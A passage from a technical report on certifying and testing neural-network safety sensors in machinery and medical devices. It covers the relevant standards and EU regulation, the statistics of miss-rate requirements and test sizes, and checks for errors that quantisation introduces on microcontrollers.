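Machine builders more often use ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). PL b and c together cover the same range of hourly failure rates as SIL 1, PL d covers the same range as SIL 2, and PL e the same range as SIL 3. IEC 62061 is an alternative for machinery that uses SILs directly.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the elements of a performance level. One is the category, which describes the circuit's structure, such as whether a second channel still works after the first fails. The others are the mean time to a dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures that the device's own checks detect), protection against a single cause disabling both channels, and the resulting hourly failure rate.

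These factors mostly describe hardware. A camera with two processors that compare their results could reach the hardware figures for PL d and still miss a kneeling worker, because both processors run the same network and make the same mistake.

Standards for particular sensors fill part of this gap. IEC 61496 covers light curtains and similar devices, and its tests check whether the device detects an object of a stated size. IEC 62998-1 applies more broadly to sensors that protect people, and could be more useful to makers of neural-network cameras. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) reproduces the opening of its latest draft, on which voting closed on 1 May 2026. The draft matches classes of sensor to SILs and PLs. It also limits how often environmental interference may stop the sensor detecting, and has the sensor pass on information about its confidence. In effect, it counts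 an undamaged sensor's failure to detect a person as a dangerous failure. Publication is due in September 2027.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 is the main international guidance on AI in safety functions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted it unchanged. The report contains no binding requirements. It classifies AI along two axes and presents this scheme as an example that others may adapt.

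The usage level describes what the AI does:

- **A1:** the AI works inside a safety system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI works inside a safety system without making those decisions, for instance as a diagnostic.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designer has separated the two.

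The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods as well, and no known methods are enough for Class III. A single device can contain several classes. The code library that does a network's arithmetic is in Class I because engineers can review it like any other software, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. A model with only a few weights can still be in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify what it has learned.

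Here is how three devices would probably fit into the scheme.

| Device | Usage level | Class of the learned part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera whose network stops a press | A1 | II at best | Extra requirements apply; in Class III, the report knows no adequate method |
| Gas detector in which a fixed threshold closes the valve and a small model looks for a coated sensor | A2 | I if engineers can analyse the model, otherwise II | Existing standards may be enough |
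| Vibration sensor whose warnings make the pump's overheating cut-out act less often | C | II | Extra requirements apply, though a failure is less critical |

A lower usage level can be misleading, as with the gas detector. The valve does not need the model, but if the maker counts the model towards the detector's diagnostic coverage, a silent failure of the model leaves a dead sensor undetected. According to the report, the assessment depends on how critical the diagnostic is. The vibration sensor would move to level D if its warnings had no effect on how often the cut-out acts.

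At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows training only during development. A network that keeps learning in the field would have to be at level D.

The scheme gives assessors no figure or test for deciding whether a network is in Class II or III. The difference is decisive for the camera, and the maker has to argue the classification case by case. Most makers will look to the system's architecture to support their argument. Egawa and Mariani (2022) presented the draft at a workshop in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* and named the main architectural options: a non-AI backup, a supervisor that enforces limits, and several different networks that vote.

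### The planned successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it ranks below a full international standard. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the specification.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry, describes the first part as requirements to be used with existing functional safety standards. The camera's maker would therefore still have to follow IEC 61508 or ISO 13849 for the electronics and ordinary software. The third part gives example applications. The comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. At that stage, national committees can still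 ask for substantial changes, and an assessor cannot yet certify a product against the text.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The EU justified the change partly by gaps in how the old directive covered AI and robotics. Under the regulation, software that performs a safety function and is sold separately counts as a safety component.

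Most makers of machinery can certify their own products, but six categories always need an outside assessor, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Protective devices that detect people are on a separate list, and their makers may certify them if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A product that follows harmonised standards is presumed to meet the law. The EU publishes references to these standards in its Official Journal, and IEC 61508 is not among them.

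The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network on a microcontroller normally has fixed weights, so its behaviour does not evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025), the testing company Intertek agrees that most deployed models are static, but argues that the regulation applies to a system's capability and not only to when it learns. Intertek concludes that pre-trained models that adapt their behaviour during operation may therefore also need outside assessment, a service it sells. Still, the criteria for the strict list give this reading some support. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology, and both problems are just as serious for a network with fixed weights.

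The dispute makes little practical difference for the camera, because there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, so the maker would probably need an outside assessor under either reading. The dispute matters more for devices on neither list. For example, a load monitor for a crane is a safety component, but the maker may be able to certify it alone if its network has fixed weights and does not count as self-evolving.

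Some of the general requirements are relevant to silent failure. If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the machine must stop. This rule covers a broken camera, but not a working camera whose network has become unreliable. Users must also be able to test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment the tests require. A maker could meet this requirement by supplying a test dummy and a procedure for placing it in the danger zone. Such a test would reveal some failures that no internal check can find.

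Machines with self-evolving behaviour have to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. A camera that makes ten decisions a second makes about 315 million a year. Even at one byte each, these would take up 315 megabytes, hundreds of times the memory of a typical microcontroller, so the maker would have to add storage or record them in less space. The regulation requires these records only so that the maker can demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for them, and does not require anyone to examine them for signs that the network is getting worse.

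### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules

The 2026 amendment took machinery, but not medical devices, out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. Until harmonised standards for machinery exist, makers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

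Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls the exclusion one of the most contentious points of the negotiations. Supporters of the exclusion argued that applying two laws to the same product duplicates work and hinders innovation. Under the original plan, a manufacturer might have had to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, expects one assessment to be enough in future.

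In the amendment's preamble, however, the European Parliament and Council state that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. They add that manufacturers can already include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality management. If so, the duplication was mostly paperwork that guidance could have reduced.

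Treating machinery and medical devices differently has some logic, because the Machinery Regulation, unlike the MDR, already covers self-evolving behaviour and records of safety decisions. But machine workers now depend on the Commission's timetable for new requirements. If these arrive on time, workers lose little, because the AI Act's duties would not have applied any earlier. If they are late or weak, no AI Act duties apply to machinery in the meantime, whereas those duties would still apply to a heart-monitoring patch. EUROGIP also warns that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The duty to monitor performance after sale matters most for silent failures, because the Machinery Regulation has no comparable duty to collect performance data from the field.

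### Certified products

A certificate covers a stated product, safety function and version. For a device with a neural network, the buyer also needs to know whether the assessor examined the network's ability to detect people or only the electronics and software around it.

The clearest claim so far comes from Invanta, which makes AI camera systems for industrial safety. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification to EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, for the company's NeuraSafe camera sensor. When NeuraSafe detects a person in a danger zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or sound a warning. Invanta calls it the first of its kind with such a certificate and says it is working towards higher levels. Invanta also sells a cheaper camera, NeuraSmart, as a supplement to other protection.

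The announcement does not name the certifier or describe what the certificate covers. The assessor may have accepted the whole chain from image to stop signal, including evidence on how often the network misses people, which would set an important precedent for a learned component at usage level A1. Or the certificate may cover only the processor, the self-checks and the stop output, and leave the buyer to validate the detection rate. Outsiders cannot tell which without the certificate and its assessment report, so the SIL 1 label alone is weak evidence about the network.

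A certificate for a different kind of sensor shows how detailed certificates can be. On 29 June 2026, the certification company exida approved the ADAR ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian maker Sonair as SIL 2 capable and PL d. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) defines the safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability, and putting the machine in a safe state. It gives the exact hardware and software versions, a diagnostic coverage of 95% and a rate of 150 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. The assessment covered IEC 61496, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849.

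The certificate does not mention a learned component, so it is not a precedent for neural networks. Even for a sensor with a learned component, the certificate's failure rate would not be enough to show that the sensor is safe, because it counts failures of the electronics, not people a working sensor misses. A buyer of a camera with a neural network would also need a figure for missed people, the conditions in which the maker measured it, and the version of the weights it applies to.

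## Setting a failure limit and testing whether it is met

ISO 14971 lets the maker decide what level of risk is acceptable, and a SIL limits how often a whole safety function may fail but does not divide that limit among the sensor, the electronics and the network. The maker therefore has to work out how often the network may miss an event and collect enough test events to show that the network stays within that limit.

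### From a hazard to a miss rate

The maker can also run the ISO 14971 calculation for the chest patch in reverse. With the same figures (2% of wearers have a dangerous pause, and one missed pause in ten leads to serious injury) and a limit of one such injury per 100,000 wearers, the miss rate m has to satisfy

0.02 × m × 0.1 ≤ 0.00001

so m can be at most 0.005, and the network must detect at least 99.5% of dangerous pauses. The other two figures come from clinical data or doctors' judgement, and the requirement is no better than they are. If one missed pause in five led to injury, the network could miss only 0.25%.

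AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for organising this work and recording the reasons behind it. Researchers at the University of York published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method with a worked example. AMLAS is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed. Its six stages run alongside development, and the maker may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

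| Stage | What the maker does | Example for the chest patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the component, the system and its surroundings, and assigns the component its safety requirements | Detect 99.5% of dangerous pauses in adults at home |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | Sensitivity per pause, also during exercise and with a loose electrode |
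| 3. Data | Sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and gathers three separate data sets | Recordings from the patch itself, labelled by cardiologists |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, logs each decision and picks one using internal test data | Choose the candidate with the best balance of misses and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data its developers have not used | A separate team keeps these recordings |
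| 6. Deployment | Checks that the requirements still hold in the complete system | Tests on patches that people are wearing |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. AMLAS provides tree-shaped templates for this argument. At the top is a claim such as "the pause detector meets its safety requirements". Narrower claims support it, for instance that the test data resemble home use, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Next to the claims, the maker records the context and assumptions they depend on. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake, counts 34 documents and other items that the AMLAS process produces.

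The tree depends on the hazard analysis having set the right requirements. If the 2% in the patch calculation is wrong, the patch can be too dangerous even if every later stage goes perfectly. This is one reason NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, written for England's health service, says clinicians should help identify the hazards before the first stage begins. The guidance also warns that a high overall score can hide poor results on rare conditions. It says the maker should add a requirement about drift at stage 2 and show at stage 6 that the device meets it. When the model is given unfamiliar data, it should either still be able to make predictions or raise a safety warning.

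AMLAS is less helpful on the arithmetic. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. They start with the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful driver, and then consider how many signs the car will pass and how many video frames will show each one. From this they require the car to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but they do not show the calculation. Their final requirement for the network is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and wrong positions, so two networks with the same score can miss different numbers of signs. A maker that uses such a score still has to check the miss rate separately.

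### From one event to one window

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries out this kind of calculation for an aircraft. A camera looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots when they approach one. The safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. The network sees each sign in 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The detector therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If the network misses it in a share p of images, and the misses are independent of one another, the probability of failure is

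P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, the sum is 0.0002, which is exactly the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the sum is about 0.00005. A network that misses one image in ten would then be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

This result depends on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera are not. He argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement as long as the maker then tests the detector on real sequences. That test is essential because, in the worst case, glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12. The detector then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, even though the network meets its requirement for single images.

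The maker of a camera that guards a press, or of a patch that classifies ten-second windows of ECG, should state the failure limit per event and test on whole events. An hour of atrial fibrillation fills 360 windows, so the patch has many chances to detect it. A four-second pause falls into only one or two windows, so the miss rate per event is close to the miss rate per window.

### How many events a test needs

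Suppose a network detects exactly 99% of events. The probability that it detects n independent events in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To show 99% sensitivity at 95% confidence, the maker needs so many events that a network this poor would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore requires 299 events with no misses. For 99.9% sensitivity, the same formula gives 2,995. Dividing three by the allowed miss rate gives approximately the same numbers.

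If the maker allows one miss, it needs 473 test events to show that the network detects at least 99% of events. If it allows two, it needs 628. It has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test, because a maker that extends the test after every miss can eventually pass a network that is not good enough.

Good networks can also fail the minimum test. One with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has a 22% chance of detecting all 299 events, and even one at 99.9% fails about a quarter of the time. A maker that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs a network with a sensitivity well above the requirement or a much larger test.

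To show 99.5% sensitivity, the patch must detect 598 pauses without a miss. If 2% of wearers have a pause, the maker would have to record about 30,000 people to collect one pause from each of 598 patients. In practice, it would look for pauses in archives or in clinics where they are common, and would then have to show that these pauses resemble those of ordinary wearers. Makers of gas detectors can produce leaks on demand, so they can collect 299 of them, but 299 releases of the same gas in the same test chamber are nearly one event repeated 299 times.

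### Clustered data

Events from the same patient or machine resemble one another, so they contain less information than the same number of events from different sources. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if events from one patient are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. For n events in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent events is

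n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 30 patients each contribute ten events, and events from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 events are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent events. If the network detects all 300, a maker that ignored the clustering would report at least 99% sensitivity at 95% confidence. With 55 independent events, the lower bound is only 94.7%.

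Longer recordings do not solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.5 between a patient's events, each patient counts as at most two independent events, however many the maker records. Thirty patients therefore provide at most 60 independent events, and reaching 299 takes at least 150 patients. At this correlation, the 1,004 episodes from 39 patients in Abbott's Holter comparison would count as about 75 independent episodes.

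The maker usually has to estimate the correlation between misses from earlier tests, because a test with no misses gives no information about whether they cluster. Without earlier data, the safest choice is to count patients or machines instead of events. This also applies to vibration data, where 1,000 windows from one failing bearing are closer to one event than to 1,000.

### False alarms and the cost of acting

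Even an embedded network with high specificity can raise many false alarms, because it makes so many decisions. A network that classifies ten-second windows makes 8,640 decisions a day. At a specificity of 99.9%, it raises about 8.6 false alarms a day, or 121 over a 14-day wear period. If the patient had one real event in that time, a technician would review about 121 false strips and one genuine one. On the Zio AT, these false alarms would also use almost a quarter of the 500 automatic transmissions. Limiting false alarms to one a day requires a specificity of 99.988%.

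A pump sensor that analyses one window an hour would raise a false alarm only about once in 42 days at the same 99.9% specificity. So a maker should state false alarms per day or per device as well as specificity.

Requiring two positive windows in a row reduces false alarms, but errors in neighbouring windows are not independent, because a loose electrode often disturbs both. If the window after a false positive is also wrong 30% of the time, 8.6 false alarms a day fall to about 2.6. Independent errors would leave fewer than one in 100 days. The rule also makes the network miss short events, such as a pause that lies within a single window.

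For an advisory device, the maker or buyer can set the alarm threshold by cost. Suppose a missed breakdown costs a plant 200,000 euros and a needless stop costs 5,000. If p is the probability of a breakdown, stopping the pump is cheaper on average when

p × 200,000 > (1 − p) × 5,000

which means when p exceeds 5,000 / 205,000, or about 2.4%. The plant should therefore stop the pump even when a breakdown is quite unlikely. About 40 needless stops cost as much as one missed breakdown.

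This threshold applies to a real probability, and a network's score is usually not one. Because faults are rare, developers often train on equal numbers of healthy and faulty examples. If only one window in 1,000 at the plant comes before a breakdown, a score of about 96% from such a network corresponds to a real probability of 2.4%. If the pump aged and the share rose to one in 100, the right score threshold would be about 71%. Costs change as well, for example when the plant buys a spare pump.

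In a safety function or a medical device, designers can use cost only to choose among thresholds that meet the allowed miss rate. NHS Digital asks manufacturers to justify the balance between sensitivity and specificity for each clinical use, since no single balance suits every use.

### Failure on demand

A gas detector can fail a leak because a part has broken or because the network does not recognise the leak. For the broken parts, engineers use the rate of dangerous undetected failures, λDU. It depends on the diagnostic coverage (DC):

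λDU = λD × (1 − DC)

where λD is the rate of all dangerous failures. The chance that an undetected failure has disabled the detector is about zero just after a proof test and grows steadily to λDU × T at the end of the proof-test interval T. A leak can come at any time in between, so the average is half the final value. Adding the network's miss rate m gives the average probability of failure on demand:

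PFD ≈ λDU × T / 2 + m

Suppose a detector has five dangerous failures per million hours, a diagnostic coverage of 80% and a proof test once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its rate of undetected dangerous failures, λDU, is then one per million hours. Multiplying this by half the test interval gives the hardware's contribution to the average probability of failure on demand, 0.000001 × 4,380 = 0.0044. This is within SIL 2, which allows at most one failure in 100 demands. Without diagnostics, the same hardware would contribute 0.022 and reach only SIL 1.

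If the network misses 2% of leaks, the total is 0.0244, so the detector falls back to SIL 1. The 2% alone rules out SIL 2, so more frequent proof tests and better diagnostics, which only reduce the hardware term, cannot restore it. The detector stays within SIL 2 only if the network misses at most 0.56% of leaks. Showing this takes about 530 independent test leaks without a miss.

If the annual proof test finds only 90% of the undetected failures and the rest remain until the plant replaces the detector after ten years, the hardware term nearly doubles, to 0.0083. Marco Knödler of Yncoris presented a formula of this type for AI in Pepperl+Fuchs' *Rückblick 3. SIL-Slam* (2022), the slides of a German meeting on functional safety. It treats the AI's errors as random failures that occur at a rate λ_AI and that tests of different thoroughness reveal at different intervals.

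That approach suits problems that arise during use, such as a corrupted weight, but not a network's ordinary misses. A network that misses 2% of leaks does so from its first day of use, and passing a proof test does not reduce that rate to zero. Knödler questioned the idea. He also quoted the argument, from an article he had co-written, that probability calculations cannot make up for a lack of systematic engineering.

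### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The limit for a camera that guards a press is a number of dangerous failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show at 95% confidence that there is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, the maker needs

t = −ln 0.05 / 0.000001 ≈ 3,000,000 hours

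without a failure. One camera would take 342 years, while 1,000 cameras would take about four months. SIL 3 needs ten times as long.

Counting demands does not make the limit easier to test. If workers reach into the press five times an hour, the limit is one missed hand in five million, and the maker would need about 15 million successful detections to show that the system meets it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that software has a failure rate even though it does not wear out. A program handles each input either correctly or incorrectly, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission would have a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing until one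 failure occurred would take, on average, over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, fixing six faults cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding just the last fault would take 340,000 years.

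A maker can also let several independently written programs vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. However, in an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing directly that the system meets the failure limit. Neural networks that vote will probably also make mistakes on the same events if developers train them on the same recordings.

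Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derive the probability that a program which has run t₀ hours without failure will run another t hours:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 10% chance of running a year. A reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and nobody knows how to convert it to another environment. Correcting a program also puts earlier evidence in doubt, because the correction can introduce a new fault.

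Neither paper rules out testing at moderate levels. Showing that a gas detector misses fewer than one leak in 100 takes tests on 299 independent leaks, which is feasible for a maker. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers wrongly credit them with proposing a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence the maker can gather. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

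Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. For a neural network, the number of independent events limits such testing, rather than computing time. A desktop computer can process years of recorded signal in a short time, so a network seems to fit the exception, but replaying old recordings does not create new leaks or new patients. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the supposedly correct answers were reliable.

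Devices in use can supply the missing hours only if somebody would notice their failures. A thousand cameras collect three million hours in four months, but if a camera overlooks a worker who then steps out of danger, nobody reports it, so these hours can't be assumed to be failure-free.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods start with a probability that the device meets the failure limit, based on what the maker already knows, and update it with the test results. This can shorten the test considerably, but the result depends on the starting belief, called the prior, and critics can fairly ask what it is based on. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem because the assessor has to make only a few statements, such as "90% confident that the device fails on at most one demand in 1,000". Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that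 gives the least favourable result.

That 90% statement is an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, where the confidence comes partly from development to SIL 3 requirements. Suppose a maker can justify it for a gas detector and wants to show fewer than one failure in 100 demands. In the worst case, a good detector fails exactly one demand in 1,000 and a bad one only just more than one in 100, because these are the hardest to tell apart. After n successful tests, the probability that the detector is good is

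0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 83 tests, instead of the 299 required by the ordinary calculation. With a starting confidence of only 50%, it takes 326 tests.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to predictions about future demands. For the same detector after 83 successful tests, their formula gives a worst-case probability of about 88% that it will detect all of the next 100 leaks. The least favourable prior is different for this question. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior can be cautious for one claim and not for another, so the maker cannot use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

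The reply to the 1993 papers is therefore sound, but much of the support for a claim must then come from the prior instead of testing. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this. They calculated that an observer who claims a median of a million hours to failure after 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed in the million hours before starting. They also calculated that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing before, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A maker would therefore need eight similar networks, all proven good enough, to justify the 90%. Few makers have that record, and following SIL 3 procedures for the code is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

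Correlated tests cause further trouble. Salako and Zhao use a model in which x is the probability of failure on a demand and λ the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If the tests are independent (λ = x), a detector that fails one demand in 100 has only a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If λ is 0.9, the chance is 73%, and the maker would need nearly 3,000 tests for the same confidence. Failures cluster in this way when a detector misses every leak of one unusual gas mixture and the tests use the same mixture many times in a row. Salako and Zhao include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation and conclude that ignoring it can make the result extremely optimistic.

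Changes in the field are harder to include. Prior evidence and test results both reflect the conditions in which the maker collected them. Pai notes that his miss rate stays constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, and he recommends considering how long that is likely to last. A plant that switches to a new solvent, or a clinic that starts using a patch on much older patients, may invalidate the old evidence without telling the maker.

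The maker can also estimate the probability that conditions change. Suppose it is 95% confident in its detector at release and estimates a 10% chance each year of a change that makes the evidence useless. If it assumes the worst about the detector after such a change, its confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 86% after one year and to 69% after three. More failure-free tests under the original conditions would hardly slow this decline. To raise its confidence again, the maker needs field evidence that conditions have not changed, or a new test under current conditions.

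## Testing the model on the chip it will run on

Even hundreds of independent test events prove little if the maker runs them on different software from what it sells. Developers usually measure accuracy on a workstation, with a version of the network that never runs in the product. *μBi-ConvLSTM* (Mandal, 2026) measured how far the two versions can differ, using a small network for wearable motion sensors. One of its tasks is to detect freezing of gait, in which a person with Parkinson's disease suddenly cannot step forward. On a desktop computer, quantisation to 8 bits lowered the F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms, from 88.1 to 87.1. On a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap microcontroller board, the 8-bit network agreed with the original on only 72.0% of the test windows. Because the task has only two possible answers, one version was wrong in each of the other windows,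 and given the original's high score, it was usually the version on the chip.

### Where errors enter

The maker rebuilds the software several times between the training code and the finished device, and each step has its own typical faults.

| Step | Typical fault | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The code uses information that the device will not have in time | Repeat the evaluation with only the data available at the moment of decision |
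| Conversion | The device's program reads the network's integer outputs as if they were probabilities | Give the original and the converted network the same inputs and compare every answer |
| 8-bit quantisation | The sample data were too weak, so strong signals clip | Include the strongest recorded signals in that comparison |
| The chip's arithmetic routines | A routine that the chip vendor has optimised rounds differently from the standard one | Compare the result of every layer with a reference |
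| Fixed-point filter | A rounded coefficient changes which frequencies pass | Run one recording through both filters and compare the samples |
| Sensor and housing | The chip's clock runs slow, or a loose mount weakens the vibration | Apply a known signal to the finished device |

An ECG classifier can take much longer to give a result than its computing time suggests. *A Cascaded Quantized Spiking Neural Network for Real-Time ECG Arrhythmia Detection* (Banjo and Ghoraani, 2026) describes a network that sorts heartbeats into four types. One of its inputs is the time until the next beat, so the device has to wait for that beat before it can classify the current one. The network needs only 11.54 milliseconds per beat, but at 60 beats a minute the wait adds about a second. A detector for long pauses could not work this way, because the next beat may not come.

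Banjo and Ghoraani also cut their recordings at heartbeats that experts had marked, but a patch has to find the beats itself. *Toward Energy-Efficient and Low-Power Arrhythmia Detection for Wearable Devices* (2026) reports results with the experts' marks and with the device's own beat detector. Only the results with the detector, which found no beat in 49 samples, show how a device would perform.

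Filters go wrong in a different way. Many microcontrollers calculate them in fixed point, which means with integers that stand for fractions. A simple filter that removes slow drift from an ECG computes

yₙ = a × (yₙ₋₁ + xₙ − xₙ₋₁), with a = 1 / (1 + 2πf / 200)

where x is the reading, y is the filtered value, f is the frequency below which the filter weakens the signal, and 200 is the number of readings a second. For the Zio AT's lower limit of 0.67 hertz, a is 0.9794. Software that stores a in steps of 1/128 has to use 125/128, which moves the limit to 0.76 hertz. At a limit of 0.05 hertz, a is 0.9984 and rounds to 1, so the filter stops removing drift altogether. Steps of 1/32,768 avoid both errors.

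### Comparing answers on the same inputs

In the easiest test, the maker runs the original and converted networks on the same inputs on a workstation and counts the answers that changed. Comparing overall accuracy is not enough, because new errors and corrected errors cancel out. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image networks and one text network with four common tools. One 8-bit image network lost only 0.15 points of accuracy on 7,854 images, yet it changed 4.07% of the answers, or about 320. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and made 114 new ones. In a heart monitor, changes like these would mean that the product misses some arrhythmias that the network in the clinical study caught.

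Rane's 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed no answers, so quantisation caused the changes, and part of its effect was due to chance. When Rane quantised the same network twice with different sets of 256 sample inputs, the two versions disagreed on 3.44% of images. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, trained one small image network five times. Quantisation reduced the number of correct answers out of 300 by 9, 7, 5 and 0 in four of the copies and raised it by 1 in the other. A maker therefore cannot assume that a new version will lose as little accuracy as the last one, and has to test the exact file it will ship.

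As a shortcut, Rane also picked, before any conversion, the 200 inputs on which the original network was least certain. All 46 converted networks that changed at least 0.5% of answers changed at least one of these 200, and none of the exact conversions did. A random set of 200 inputs missed four of the 46. For an ECG network, the equivalent would be the windows whose scores lie closest to the alarm threshold. The set should also contain strong signals, because badly quantised networks changed answers that the original had given with high confidence. Rane worked with images and sentences on desktop-type processors, so a device maker should first check the method on its own signals.

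### Replaying recorded signals on the chip

In the next test, the maker loads recorded signals onto the chip and runs the complete program on them. Running the 8-bit file on a workstation cannot replace this test, because the workstation uses its own arithmetic routines. Yadav tested one 8-bit network in TensorFlow Lite, a common toolkit for small networks. The network classified 262 of 300 photographs correctly with the default routines and 265 with the reference routines, which define the expected result. Across 430 networks the average difference was close to zero, but for individual networks it reached 13 photographs.

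Yadav then ran the networks on two chips. The main network crashed on the first, an ESP32-S3, because a routine from the chip's vendor wrote past the end of its memory. After a repair, every output for 20 photographs matched the reference. The program ran normally on the second, an RP2040, and produced plausible probabilities, but the smallest network's answer differed from the reference on 2 of 20 photographs. Yadav recorded a checksum after every layer and traced the difference to a layer that averages values, but the cause inside that layer is still unknown.

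A quick check could miss errors on the chip. When a network is confident, most of its 8-bit outputs are at the limits of the number format, which hides small errors. In Yadav's first check of the RP2040, all 7 outputs at a limit matched the reference, but only 3 of the other 11 did. Makers should therefore compare the values that the final layer converts into probabilities, and include inputs on which the network is less confident.

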